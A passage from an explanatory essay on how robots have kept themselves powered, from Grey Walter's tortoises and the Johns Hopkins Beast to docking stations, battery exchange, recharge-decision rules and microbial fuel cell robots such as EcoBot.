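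It would have been hard in 1949 to test properly whether the tortoises fed themselves. Someone would have had to leave one running until its battery was low, and the Grey Walter Online Archive describes Elmer and Elsie as rather unreliable and in need of frequent attention. The later tortoises were sometimes unreliable too. Nahum (2021), in *Tortoises and Turing*, recounts that when Alan Turing visited the Festival's science display in August 1951, they were so unresponsive that his friend Robin Gandy joked that one of them had general paralysis of the insane. Other scientists had little interest in checking Walter's claims. Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, writes that they commonly dismissed the machines as toys, partly because of the publicity.

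In *The Living Brain*, Walter called the recharging arrangement "very far from perfect" and had no doubt that, left to themselves, most of the creatures would "perish by the wayside". They would run out of energy while looking for a bright enough light, or while struggling with obstacles and each other. This is plausible given the circuit, because a tortoise with a weakening battery would have to be closer to the hutch lamp to detect it. The manuscript contains a similar prediction about an experiment in which Elsie moved between two candles: the robot will keep circling between them until something else attracts it or "it perishes for want of nourishment".

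Elsie may still have recharged without help at some point. It had a charger for a while and could get into the hutch, and Holland considers the scheme obviously satisfactory in principle. Establishing that it worked would take a record of Elsie entering the hutch with a low battery and leaving without help with a full one, but no such record has turned up.

Popular accounts usually leave out this doubt. Time reported in the early 1950s that bright light led the tortoises to their food, meaning current for their batteries. In IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor*, a tortoise with low batteries goes to the hutch and recharges, and Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* says the robots' system directed them there. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes them dancing near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then going in, but nobody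 has documented this behaviour. In *W. Grey Walter*, Sabbatini's caption to a photograph of a tortoise entering its hutch explains that a weakening battery had overcome its response to the light. The institute's description of Elsie entering the hutch mentions a start in the dark and a beam of light, but no weakening battery.

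## How do robots find a power source, and how long have they kept going?

*The Mobile Automaton*, a short 1962 report from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, describes a robot that drove around the laboratory's corridors for 21 hours without help and plugged itself into wall sockets about 25 times. Nobody has found a similar record for Elsie. The Johns Hopkins robot became known as Ferdinand.

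George Carlton's group wanted the robot Ferdinand to survive in a building that nobody had altered for it, so it had to recharge from ordinary sockets and cope with obstacles such as stairs.

### Finding a socket by touch

Ferdinand felt its way along the wall with a retractable arm. Two microswitches, which close at a light touch, kept contact with the wall, and two more detected the outline of the cover plate around a socket. If the battery was below a set level when the arm met a plate, the robot stopped and a motor pushed two prongs into the socket. If the socket was dead, Ferdinand withdrew the prongs immediately and looked for another. Otherwise it stayed until its ammeter showed enough charge, then withdrew them and drove on.

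Ferdinand's way of recharging was an advance on the tortoises' hutch. Unlike Elsie, Ferdinand had a signal for low charge. It also tested each socket by trying to draw current from it.

When the arm ran into a door frame, vending machine or banister, its support bent inwards and closed a switch that made the arm retract. When a bumper detected an obstacle in front, the robot backed off and turned. Four sensors rested on the floor just ahead of the wheels. At the top of a staircase they dropped, and the robot stopped, reversed and turned away.

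Ferdinand did all this without a computer. A network of logic circuits received 17 on-off signals and produced six, which controlled everything the robot did. The engineers built the circuits by hand from transistors and diodes, mostly as NOR gates, each of which is on only when all its inputs are off. Ron McConnell, who joined the project as a student engineer in 1963, later described the circuits in letters on the Cybernetic Zoo page *1962-5 – Hopkins Beast Autonomous Robot Mod II (with Vision)*.

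In a simplified example, one wire is on while the battery is well charged, and another is on while the arm is not touching a cover plate. A NOR gate connected to both wires turns on only when the battery is low and the arm is touching a plate, which is when the robot should stop and push out its prongs. Seventeen on-off signals have 131,072 possible combinations, but the engineers didn't need a rule for each one, because each gate responds only to the few signals that reach it.

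During the 21-hour run, Ferdinand started recharging every 50 minutes on average. It drove around a loop of two halls and two connecting corridors, and used four sockets. Its arm worked at only one height, so it couldn't use most of the sockets in the building.

### The Beast

The laboratory's second robot, which engineers called Mod II and journalists called the Beast, was larger and had a better arm. The Computer History Museum's *The Beast* dates it to 1961, but that year fits Ferdinand better. Hall's *Machine "Thinks" for Itself*, published in Science News Letter in March 1964, reported that the Beast had been operating for almost a year. *Autonomous Systems* (Watson and Scheidt, 2005), an account from the same laboratory, dates its demonstration to 1964.

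According to McConnell, the Beast's arm first felt for something as wide as a cover plate, then moved up and down to find its top and bottom. This let the robot use sockets at different heights. Some of the building's three-hole sockets were upside down, so if the plug did not go in, the robot tried again at the right height for an upside-down socket. If it plugged in and found no current, a function the engineers named THWIT, for "The Hell With It", made it unplug and drive on.

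The engineers then added sonar, using ultrasonic parts from Zenith television remote controls, so the Beast could travel down the middle of a corridor instead of scraping along the wall. In one early test, the sonar lost control of the robot where both walls were too far away.

Accounts differ on how the Beast detected sockets. Moravec (1998), in *Hopkins Beast*, describes a photocell circuit that detected sockets contrasting with the wall, and the museum also mentions photocells and black sockets. McConnell, who worked on the robot, remembered a vidicon, an early television camera tube, and a circuit that looked for rectangles with roughly the proportions of a cover plate, even from across the hall. He was writing more than forty years later, but Cybernetic Zoo supports his account by identifying a vidicon in a photograph of the machine. Either way, the Beast could now detect a socket without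 touching it, although it still used its arm to plug in.

The Beast's surroundings were more hazardous than the engineers had expected. Cables hung from the ceiling during building work, and open doors led into cluttered offices. The engineers set the robot's main behaviour by plugging cables into a panel on top of it, so they could add routines as problems came up. In "Rattle-out" the Beast shook itself to get free, and in "Pirouette" it spun around. Timed circuits also made it abandon anything it had repeated for too long.

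### How long did the Beast run?

The Beast's longest run lasted 40.6 hours and ended with a mechanical failure, according to Cybernetic Zoo. McConnell also remembered a run of more than 40 hours and said the battery lasted about three hours, so the robot must have recharged repeatedly.

However, the 40.6 hours may not have been continuous. In *A Visit With Mod II* (1964), a reporter for *Mechanix Illustrated* describes arriving on a Monday to watch a survival test and finding the Beast in the workshop. It had plugged itself in late on Friday, and the engineers had then carted it away to finish charging and left it switched off for the weekend. When the reporter was ready, they put it back at the same socket and resumed the test. If they timed the longest run this way, it could have included long breaks in which people looked after the robot.

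The article is still valuable as an outsider's account of the robot plugging itself in. The reporter watched the Beast follow the wall, cross the hall, get its head stuck in stair railings and free itself. It then returned to the socket where it had started, adjusted its prongs and plugged in. Charging was supposed to take about 40 minutes, so everyone went to the cafeteria. When they came back, the Beast had left the socket early and was driving around in an odd, stop-and-go way. Its circuits tended to heat up during charging and malfunction until they cooled.

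Seeing the Beast recharge in a demonstration does not prove that a low battery prompted it. The engineers could radio it a command that meant "You are hungry" even when its battery was well charged. McConnell says they used such commands only for tests and demonstrations.

Cybernetic Zoo also gives totals of 1,929 running hours and 1,669 charging hours, without a source for either. If the first figure includes the second, the Beast spent 260 hours, or 13 per cent of its operating life, not charging. Hall's article makes this reading plausible, because it reported more than 400 hours of operation by early 1964, with over three-quarters of that time spent charging.

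These proportions are hard to reconcile with a three-hour battery. If a typical charge took 40 minutes, the Beast would have driven for only about six minutes between charges. It may often have topped up a battery that was far from empty, or the totals may include long charges in the workshop. A robot's reported survival time can therefore be mostly time spent charging.

### Ordinary sockets, found by camera and laser

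Forty years after Ferdinand, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used an on-board network of computers to tackle the same problem. *A Self-Feeding Robot* (Torres-Jara, 2002) describes how it wandered around the ninth floor of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and used a camera to look for sockets when it needed to recharge.

The robot learned to recognise sockets by a method developed for detecting faces. Torres-Jara gave a learning program pictures with and without sockets. The program used boosting, which combines many simple visual tests, each only slightly useful, into a more reliable one. The method assumed that a socket would be upright and on a flat wall. Once the robot had found a socket, it drove closer and used the camera to line up a plug on its arm. It also controlled how hard the arm pushed, because a plug that is slightly out of line will jam if the arm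 simply drives it forward.

Willow Garage's PR2, a research robot with two arms, later opened doors and plugged itself into ordinary sockets. It used laser scanners to find three-pin wall sockets. Another robot guided its plug by sensing the electromagnetic field around a socket. In principle, this method could also tell a live socket from a dead one before the plug touched it, whereas Ferdinand had to plug in to find out.

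### Chargers made for robots

A robot can find power more easily if it has its own charger. *Recharge docking system for mobile robot*, a patent, describes recharging as difficult and disruptive. One existing method was for someone to wheel a charger out to the robot. The patented system instead guides the robot back from anywhere on its patrol path. SAGE, a tour robot at the Carnegie Museum of Natural History, also returned to its charger by itself, but Torres-Jara notes that it relied on very visible markers to find the charger.

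Silverman, Nies and Jung (2002), in *Staying Alive*, designed and built a fixed docking station together with a matching mechanism for a Pioneer 2DX, a small wheeled research robot. Software monitored the battery voltage, controlled the docking and handled errors. Deciding when to stop work and recharge is a separate problem. The simplest rule is to recharge when the voltage falls below a fixed threshold.

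At the University of Tsukuba in Japan, a robot named Yamabico-Liv went in and out of its charging station every ten minutes for more than a week (Hada and Yuta, 2001, *A first-stage experiment of long term activity of autonomous mobile robot*). It seems to have followed a schedule rather than responded to a low battery, but this was still a demanding test of docking.

A robot that recharges every ten minutes must dock about 1,000 times in a week. If any failed docking ends the run and the dockings are independent, a robot that succeeds 99 times out of 100 has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, of lasting the week. With 999 successes out of 1,000, the chance is only about 37 per cent.

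If the robot with a 99 per cent success rate gets a second attempt after each failure, and that attempt is just as likely to work, only one docking in 10,000 fails completely. Its chance of lasting the week rises to about 90 per cent. A second attempt helps much less if the cause of the failure is still there, such as a chair in front of the charger. Functions like THWIT were still useful, because a robot that could leave a bad socket and find another did not need every attempt to succeed.

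Long runs also test more than a robot's ability to dock. In *The Second Stage Experiments on Long Term Activity of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2002), Hada and Yuta argue that researchers should judge a robot's autonomy by how long it lasts as well as by how complex its task is. Their next experiment had a robot navigate a corridor repeatedly for a week. They wanted a robot that did useful work and needed maintenance only once a week or once a month, so they expected people to keep looking after it.

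Chargers of this kind are now common in homes, where robot vacuum cleaners routinely drive back to their docks. Johnson Wax had asked the Beast's engineers in the 1960s whether a robot floor waxer was feasible. Each dock serves only one building, and someone has to install it and keep the way to it clear.

### Exchanging the battery

A robot does no work while it stands at a charger, and the Beast evidently lost a lot of time this way. Vaussard, Rétornaz and Roelofsen (2013), in *Towards Long-Term Collective Experiments*, avoided most of this delay with a station that exchanges batteries. Packs charge in a rotating barrel, and a robot docks only while the station swaps its used pack for a charged one. Each exchange interrupted the robot's work for about 40 seconds.

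All 46 exchanges in the trials succeeded, and experiments in three different arenas ran for more than eight hours. These results are encouraging but do not show that the station would run for weeks, because a station that failed on average once in every 16 exchanges would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 46 in a row.

Exchanging packs does not make them charge faster. If a pack runs a robot for one hour and takes two hours to charge, the station needs two packs charging for each one in use. People have to supply those extra packs and replace them when they wear out.

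Another design brings the battery to the robot. In *Development of a Battery Support System for the Prolonged Activity of Mobile Robots*, a working robot monitors its own charge and position. When its charge falls below a threshold, a central computer sends a second robot, which docks with the first and exchanges batteries with it. Whether the machine restores its own charge depends on whether "the machine" means the working robot or the whole group. The working robot takes part in the exchange but relies on the computer and the second robot for a fresh battery. The group restores the charge without human help, as long as the charging station has power.

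In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech announced Walker S2, a commercial humanoid robot that the company says can exchange its own batteries. It would take an independent test over days or weeks, rather than a demonstration of one exchange, to show how long such a robot can keep going. The test would need to count failed exchanges and the times when staff had to help.

### Running on sunlight

Solar robots do not have to find a socket. Torres-Jara points out that Sojourner, the small rover NASA landed on Mars in 1997, did not need to search for energy because its panels supplied power as soon as sunlight reached them. A solar robot's movements may therefore do little to restore its charge beyond keeping its panels in the light.

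Storage is still a problem. NASA's later rovers Spirit and Opportunity kept working on Mars for years after NASA expected them to fail. But Scientific American reported that they depended on batteries, because their solar panels collected too little power at a time for the most demanding operations. Allen Sirota, who supervised a robotics hardware group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compared storing power to "making deposits in the battery bank". Opportunity went silent during a dust storm in 2018.

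According to a field log from Dartmouth, a solar robot ran out of power on a much shorter trip. It had set off with its batteries less than half charged, after a day and a half of bench tests. As the light faded, the sun shone only on the one panel the team had not managed to get working. The robot kept going for a while, probably by drawing more heavily on its batteries. When the sunlight had fallen to about 15 per cent of its earlier level, the batteries could no longer keep it moving. The team stopped the test about half a mile from the destination.

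The weather was only part of the reason the robot didn't finish the trip. It might have finished with full batteries or a working panel, and both depended on what people had done before it set off.

### What people still supplied

None of these robots produced its own energy source. Some plugged into a public electricity grid, and others used special chargers that people had to build and install. The endurance figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the robots.

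| Robot | Reported performance | What it relied on people for |
|---|---|---|
| Ferdinand | 21 hours and about 25 feedings | Mains electricity and sockets at the right height |
| The Beast | A longest run of 40.6 hours | Mains electricity, workshop care and repairs |
| Yamabico-Liv | More than a week, with a docking cycle every 10 minutes | A charging station and its power supply |
| Vaussard and colleagues' robots | 46 successful exchanges out of 46 | An exchange station and spare batteries |
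| Dartmouth's solar robot | Stopped half a mile short | Battery preparation and panel repairs |

Other problems can still stop a robot that recharges reliably. *Good News/Bad News* (Rigsby, 2021) describes Roamer, a small home-built robot that stores its energy in capacitors. Over a long period it never failed to find its charger, but it sometimes ended up with its wheels off the ground. Its motors also wore out after running for 12 to 14 hours a day, and it could not repair them.

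Recharging an empty battery is easier than repairing a worn motor. The Johns Hopkins project ended in the 1960s when the laboratory ran out of money for it, and the robots went to the laboratory's museum. In the 1970s, McConnell heard that someone had charged one of them and that it ran.

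## How does a robot decide when to stop working and recharge?

A robot that can reliably find its charger and dock will still run out of power if it heads back too late. The simplest safe rule is to turn back when the battery has just enough energy left for the return trip plus a reserve.

Suppose a robot draws 25 watts, drives at 0.5 metres per second and is working 900 metres from its charger. The drive back takes half an hour and uses 12.5 watt-hours. If the owner wants a reserve of 5 watt-hours, the robot must turn back when its battery is down to 17.5 watt-hours.

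The reserve covers unexpected problems. If a locked door adds 300 metres to the route, the trip uses 16.7 watt-hours and the robot gets home with less than one left. If another robot is on the charger and the robot has to wait 30 minutes, drawing 10 watts, it uses 5 watt-hours, which is the whole reserve. The robot can handle either problem but not both. If the owner expects both and still wants 5 watt-hours left at the end, the robot must turn back when its battery is down to 26.7 watt-hours.

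When the energy needed for the trip varies, the owner has to choose how often the robot may fail. If that energy follows a bell curve with an average of 12.5 watt-hours and a standard deviation of 2.5, a reserve of 5 watt-hours above the average is too small on about one trip in 44. Cutting that to one in 1,000 takes a reserve of about 7.7 watt-hours, which shortens the robot's working time by about six and a half minutes per trip.

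Many robots use a fixed threshold instead, which is easier to program but ignores distance. A robot with its threshold fixed at 17.5 watt-hours would stop work at that level even when it was only 90 metres from the charger and needed 6.25 watt-hours, including the reserve. It would lose 27 minutes of work unnecessarily. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, cite their earlier study of a surveying task, in which an adaptive threshold produced more work than a fixed one. A method that maximised the rate of energy intake did much better than either.

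### Building the margin into the controller

The return-trip rule can also work as a continuous limit on where the robot may go. Control theorists, among them Magnus Egerstedt and his colleagues, do this with a control barrier function, a quantity that the controller must never allow to fall below zero. For the robot above, a suitable quantity is the spare energy

h = E − R − cd

where E is the energy in the battery, R is the reserve, d is the distance to the charger and c is the energy needed per metre. At 25 watts and 0.5 metres per second, c is 50 joules per metre. The controller allows only those movements that satisfy

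ḣ ≥ −γh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant that the designer picks. The less energy there is to spare, the more slowly the robot may use it up.

If the robot always draws 25 watts, h falls by 50 joules a second when it drives directly away from the charger at full speed, because it is using energy and lengthening the trip home. When it stays at the same distance, h falls by 25 joules a second. When it drives home at full speed, h stays constant. With γ set at 0.01 per second, the robot can move in any direction while h is above 5,000 joules (1.4 watt-hours). At 2,500 joules, it can keep working where it is but can't move further away. As h approaches zero, it must drive straight home at full speed.

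The advantage of this method is that the working program needs no information about batteries. The program outputs a movement, and the controller changes it only as much as the limit requires.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if its figures are right. If thick carpet raises the power draw to 30 watts, the 900-metre trip uses 15 watt-hours, including half the reserve. At 35 watts, the robot arrives with an empty battery. Changing γ doesn't help if the charger is broken.

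Better hardware can make the problem easier, but it doesn't guarantee a solution. TU Darmstadt's *CapBot presented at ICRA 2025* (2025) describes a swarm of battery-free robots that charge quickly and share energy. Fast charging shortens queues at the charger, and a robot that can get energy from another robot may not have to go all the way back.

### The basic cycle

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour at Oxford, and his colleague Emmet Spier looked at the whole pattern of a robot's life instead of a single trip, and called this pattern a basic cycle (*Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, 1997). As Wawerla explains in his thesis on robot energy management, the robot works, looks for energy and refuels, then starts again. Working uses energy but may earn money. Searching uses energy and earns nothing, and refuelling restores energy, sometimes at a price.

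McFarland pictured each of the robot's needs as an axis in a space, with the robot's condition as a moving point. A "lethal hull" surrounds the space and marks the limits beyond which the robot cannot keep going. These limits serve the same purpose as the limits on Ashby's essential variables. A robot is self-sufficient if it can repeat its cycle without drifting towards the hull.

The robot from the first example might have an 80 watt-hour battery and a charger that adds 50 watts. It drives to work for half an hour, works for two hours, turns back when 17.5 watt-hours remain, and gets home with 5. Recharging takes an hour and a half, so the robot works for two hours in every four and a half. If it turned back an hour earlier, it would work for one hour in every three.

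If another robot pushes it off the charger after an hour, half an hour early, it starts the next cycle with 55 watt-hours and reaches the workplace with 42.5. If it tried to work for two hours as before, it would run flat there after about an hour and 42 minutes. It has to shorten its shift or find more charging time, and either one changes the rest of the day's schedule.

### Two needs at once

Spier and McFarland thought a robot with a single need was too simple for studying decisions, so they turned to the two-resource problem, in which a robot or animal needs two things, such as food and water, and can't collect both at once. Wawerla objects that the difficulty comes from the number of competing actions, not the number of resources. A robot that both eats fungi and collects them for its owner has only one resource, but it still has to decide when to leave a shrinking patch for a fresh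 one. The objection is sound, though two resources make the conflict easy to see.

The rule McFarland and Spier used goes back to work by McFarland and Richard Sibly in the 1970s. For resources A and B, it is:

consume A if dₐrₐkₐ > d_b r_b k_b, and otherwise consume B

The deficit d is how far the robot is below its full supply. The availability r is how plentiful the resource is, and the accessibility k limits how fast the robot can take it in. McFarland and Spier combined r and k into a single "cue", which their robots calculated from sensor readings. Under the rule, the robot multiplies each deficit by the cue for the resource that would reduce it, and pursues the resource with the larger product.

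The multiplication follows from assuming that the harm from each deficit grows as its square, so that one large deficit is much worse than two moderate ones. The total harm is then dₐ² + d_b². Consuming A lowers dₐ at the rate rₐkₐ, so the total falls at the rate 2dₐrₐkₐ. The rule selects the resource that reduces the total fastest at that moment. Sibly and McFarland chose the square for mathematical convenience.

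Because the rule depends only on the present moment, it can make a robot dither. For example, a floor-washing robot might have a charger at one end of a building and a tap at the other, five minutes apart. Each deficit falls by 2 for every minute the robot spends at the matching station and rises by 1 for every other minute. If both cues are always 1, the robot goes to the station that matches its larger deficit.

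| Minute | What the robot has just done | Charge deficit | Water deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arrived at the charger | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | Charged for one minute | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | Driven to the tap | 13 | 15 |
| 7 | Taken on water for one minute | 14 | 13 |
| 12 | Driven back to the charger | 19 | 18 |

After 12 minutes the robot is back where it started, with both deficits 9 points higher. If it stops working when a deficit reaches 100, it has about two hours left, although it has plenty of charge and water within reach.

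A cue that weakens with distance can prevent this. If the cue is 1 for the resource beside the robot and 0.4 for the one at the far end of the building, the robot stays at the charger until its charge deficit is less than 0.4 times its water deficit. After a few trips it settles into a 30-minute cycle, with ten minutes at each end, and neither deficit ever goes above 28. Wawerla and Vaughan criticise the rule because it doesn't plan ahead or consider what the robot loses by switching. The example partly supports their criticism, since the rule accounts for the five-minute drive only through the cue, and works only if someone has chosen a suitable cue.

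The rule has a worse problem when no charger is in sight. The energy cue is then zero, and zero multiplied by any deficit is zero, so the robot keeps working until its battery runs out. Spier's solution was an "ambient cue", a small value that represents the likelihood that there is a charger somewhere. The size of this cue determines when the robot starts searching. If the product for work is 10, an ambient cue of 0.2 makes the robot search once its energy deficit passes 50. With a cue of 0.1, it would not start until the deficit passed 100, which is too late if 100 means a flat battery.

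Spier and McFarland compared their cue and deficit rule with four others in simulation, varying how far the robot could sense and how the resources were spread out. The first of the four took the closest resource, the second pursued the larger deficit, and the third chose the lowest estimated cost. The fourth also used estimated cost, but took the closest resource if its first choice was out of sight. Spier concluded that the cue and deficit rule did very well everywhere and lost only once, to the fourth rule. Wawerla, looking at the same graphs, rates those two about equal and points out that taking the closest resource also did remarkably well. Multiplying cue by deficit is therefore a good rule, but much of its success may come from not driving far. Lowe later used a two-resource problem to test a simulated robot whose energy came from a modelled microbial fuel cell.

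### The Brussels ecosystem

McFarland also helped to design an arena in which real robots had to work for their electricity. Around 1990 he and Luc Steels, of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, began by rebuilding Grey Walter's tortoises in Lego with digital electronics. These robots could measure their battery charge and recharge by sliding into a station marked with a light. But Steels explains in *Intelligence with Representation* that a robot that could stay in the station forever had no reason to leave.

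The researchers therefore added boxes of lamps that competed with the charging station for current. When all the lamps were fully lit, they drained the station. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box, which left more current for charging. The lamp slowly brightened again, so the robots had to keep alternating between dimming the lamps and charging.

Steels, in *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, describes the program. Each behaviour, such as driving forward or turning towards a light, continually added its own adjustment to the speeds of the two motors, and no central part of the program chose between them. The adjustment that steered the robot towards the blue light on the charging station was

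factor × (difference in blue light between left and right) × energy debt

where the energy debt increased as the battery ran down. A robot with a full battery largely ignored the blue light, while one with a low battery turned towards it strongly. This is close to multiplying a cue by a deficit, except that the products were added together and the larger one didn't win outright. A robot on its way to the charger could therefore still push against a box that it happened to pass.

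The robot had a constant tendency to drive forward, but incoming current held it still at the station. When the current dropped, because the battery was nearly full or the lamps were drawing too much, the robot drove off without needing a timer. A second variable then increased its attraction to the yellow lamps in the boxes. It repeatedly hit a box, backed away and turned towards the light again, until the lamp was too dim to attract it. According to Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem*, nobody programmed the number of bumps.

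The original paper reports that the complete system worked in demonstrations, but it gives no running times, and a sturdier robot meant to operate for days was still under construction. It also says that a single robot could not survive alone in the arena, then that the system worked with one robot as well as with two. Ars Electronica (1995) repeats the claim that one robot could not survive alone. The strength of the lamps could have differed between trials, but without survival times it is hard to know how much the robots depended on each other.

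A later experiment gives clearer evidence that the need for energy can shape a robot's schedule. Each robot had a "work" setting that determined how strongly it pursued the boxes. The setting went down slightly when the station had more than enough energy to fill the robot's battery, and went up when it had too little. Steels expected two robots to end up sharing the work equally. Sometimes they did, but at other times one did twice as much as the other.

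This division of labour could start by chance, when one robot happened to do slightly less work. The other then found less energy at the station and worked harder on its next cycle. That left more energy for the first robot, which worked even less. The process had a limit, because if the busier robot had run flat, the other would soon have followed. The researchers had written the rule for adjusting the setting, but the division of labour came from the robots' shared energy supply.

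Steels also tried, in simulation, to have a robot learn which behaviour to use in each situation. The program tested a link between a sensor and a behaviour, recorded the highest and lowest energy levels over a short period, and kept the link if the midpoint between them had risen. The roboticist Andreas Birk objected that this was too slow for a robot about to run out of power. He proposed a faster signal, the change in the current drawn from the battery. The current rises when the motors push against an obstacle and falls when the robot touches the charger. The idea is sensible, but Wawerla found no performance results for Birk's version.

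### Learning to catch batteries

In Japan, Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe built a colony of 22-centimetre wheeled robots called Cyber Rodents, which recharged from battery packs in their surroundings. Doya presents them as a way to study learning under the constraints of self-preservation and self-reproduction. According to OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group*, each robot could see in all directions and detect nearby objects by infrared. The robots "reproduced" by exchanging programs or data over an infrared link, so their offspring were software.

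The Cyber Rodents used reinforcement learning, in which a program becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. As MIT Technology Review's *i rodent* reports, the rewards included one for approaching a battery pack. The Brussels robots' steering, by contrast, depended directly on a measured energy debt. A reward for approaching a pack is a number that a programmer has assigned to a useful event, and a robot could earn it without touching the pack or gaining any charge.

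The project shows that robots can learn to seek energy without a programmer specifying every movement. To show that the robots could power themselves with the battery packs they caught, the researchers would have to compare the charge gained with the energy spent on the chase over many captures. The robots also depended on people to supply the packs.

### Whose payoff?

All these methods assume that the robot should keep going, but its owner may not want it to. Wawerla and Vaughan studied a robot that travels between a charger and a workplace and earns a reward for each second of work. Work done after t seconds is worth βᵗ, where β is slightly below 1, so the reward shrinks over time. A lower β makes it shrink faster, which suits urgent jobs such as a rescue.

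Because early work is worth more, the robot should never turn back with energy to spare. It should either leave with just enough to reach the charger or use up everything at work and stop there for good. If R₀ is the reward from the first work period, T is the length of a full cycle and R₊ is the extra reward from spending the return-trip energy on work, then going on for ever is better when

R₀ / (1 − βᵀ) > R₀ + R₊

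The left side adds up the rewards from all future cycles, each worth βᵀ times the one before. The right side is the reward for one long final shift.

In the simulation, the drive between the work site and the charger took about 85 seconds and used enough energy for about 42 seconds of work. The theory predicted a break-even point at β = 0.9979, where work loses half its value every five and a half minutes, and the simulated robot's rewards closely matched this prediction. When work lost value faster than this, the robot earned more reward by working until its battery ran out than by leaving to recharge.

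A partial charge was sometimes better than a full one. With β at 0.9997, the optimal charging time for a robot that kept returning to work was 1,219 seconds in theory and 1,170 in simulation, about a quarter of the time needed to fill its battery. The simulation assumed perfect docking and a constant charging rate, so a real robot would need a larger safety margin.

The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda described the same relationship between energy and work in 1962. He imagined a robot on a distant planet that collects uranium ore and eats fungi for energy. The ore is valuable in itself, but the fungi are valuable only because they let the robot collect more ore. Wawerla makes the robot's owner explicit by adding an entrepreneur, and the robot exists only because this entrepreneur is interested in the task.

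Wawerla and Vaughan call this a key difference between robots and animals, because a robot's owner is indifferent to how long it lasts. Animals sometimes give up survival for something else, as Pacific salmon do when they spawn once and die, but no owner chose that exchange for them. The simulated robot's owner could lower β from 0.999 to 0.99, without changing the battery, charger or body, and the robot would work until it stopped instead of going home to recharge.

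## How can a robot run on food, and what have such robots done?

Ferdinand and the Brussels robots ran on electricity that people supplied through sockets and charging stations. A robot that digests food generates its own electricity, which could be useful in a sewer or under the sea, where there is plenty of organic matter but no sockets or sunlight. Engineers have built several working robots like this since 2000, but they produce so little power that one of the most successful took eleven days to travel two metres.

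### How bacteria make a current

Most of these robots get their electricity from microbial fuel cells. Each cell has two compartments separated by a membrane, with an electrode in each. Bacteria and food go into one compartment, which contains no oxygen. The bacteria get energy from the food by taking electrons from it, and they must then pass those electrons on to something else. Animals pass them to the oxygen they breathe, but these bacteria have none, so some of the electrons end up on the electrode in their compartment, the anode.

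The electrons flow through a wire to the robot's circuits and then to the other electrode, the cathode. Digestion also releases protons, which are hydrogen atoms without their electrons. The protons cross the membrane to the cathode, where they combine with the electrons and oxygen to form water.

Acetate, the dissolved form of the acid in vinegar, is a simple example of a fuel. The reaction at the anode is

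CH₃COO⁻ + 2H₂O → 2CO₂ + 7H⁺ + 8e⁻

and the reaction at the cathode is

2O₂ + 8H⁺ + 8e⁻ → 4H₂O

where H⁺ is a proton and e⁻ is an electron. Each acetate ion supplies eight electrons, and two molecules of oxygen take them up. (The eighth proton comes from the liquid in the cell.) Burning the acid would also produce carbon dioxide and water, but all the energy would turn into heat. In the fuel cell, part of it goes through the wire as current.

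The electrons also have to get from the bacteria to the anode, and Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman describe three ways in *Energetically Autonomous Robots*. A dye such as methylene blue can enter a bacterium, pick up an electron and carry it to the anode, but the dye breaks down after three or four weeks and someone has to replace it. Some bacteria make their own carrier by turning sulphate into sulphide, which gives up electrons at the anode. *Geobacter sulfurreducens* needs no carrier, because it attaches to the anode in a single layer and passes electrons to it directly. It can also live on acetate that other bacteria excrete as waste, so a mixture of species may get more energy from a meal than a single species.

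### Why the power is so low

Inside a bacterium, a molecule called NADH carries electrons taken from food. The voltage difference between NADH and oxygen is 1.14 volts, according to Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman's *Artificial Metabolism*. A fuel cell that collected electrons from NADH without losing any energy would give that voltage. Real fuel cells give about 0.7 volts with nothing connected to them, because the bacteria keep some of the energy and the reactions at the electrodes use up more. When current flows, the voltage falls further because the liquid, the membrane and the electrodes all resist the current.

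*Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) reports that a typical cell made for EcoBot-II produced about 20 microwatts (millionths of a watt) at 0.35 volts, a current of 57 microamps from a 270-square-centimetre electrode. At eight electrons per acetate ion, that current would use up only about 0.4 milligrams of acetate a day, and the power is low partly because so little food reacts at a time.

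An ordinary AA battery holds 4.2 watt-hours, according to UWE. Eight cells producing 20 microwatts each would take three years to deliver that much energy. But the fuel cells can go on producing current for as long as someone or something keeps the bacteria alive.

Low voltage is a separate problem. A single cell can't charge a capacitor above about 0.7 volts, which is too little to run the robots' motors. Engineers therefore connect cells in series so that their voltages add up. EcoBot-I's eight cells gave 5.4 volts with no load connected. Eight cells working at 0.35 volts each, as in EcoBot-II, give 2.8 volts.

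When cells are stacked in series, the same current has to pass through all of them, so one weak cell holds back the others. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman tested twelve dye-based cells, connected as four parallel groups of three. When they added a load, the voltage fell by 36 per cent, and after four days it had fallen by more than half. The choice of bacteria can matter as much as the number of cells. A single cell with sulphide-producing bacteria lost only 21 per cent under the same resistance, because sulphide had built up inside it while no current was flowing.

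Even a good stack of microbial fuel cells cannot drive a motor continuously, so robots like EcoBot-II stop to recharge their capacitors between short bursts of activity. Ieropoulos, Greenman and Melhuish (2003), in *Imitating Metabolism*, call this "pulsed behaviour". They add that such a robot will need more than a low-battery warning. In a larger system with flowing liquids, it would also have to monitor the temperature, acidity and liquid level around the bacteria, because its capacitors could be full while the bacteria charging them were dying.

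The energy a capacitor releases depends on the voltages at which the burst starts and stops:

E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²)

Here C is the capacitance, V₁ is the upper voltage and V₂ is the lower one. EcoBot-I started its motors at 2.83 volts and stopped them at 1.93. Because the energy depends on the square of the voltage, the capacitors still held nearly half their energy when the robot stopped, and the cells only had to replace the rest before the next burst.

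### Sugar, slugs and the first EcoBot

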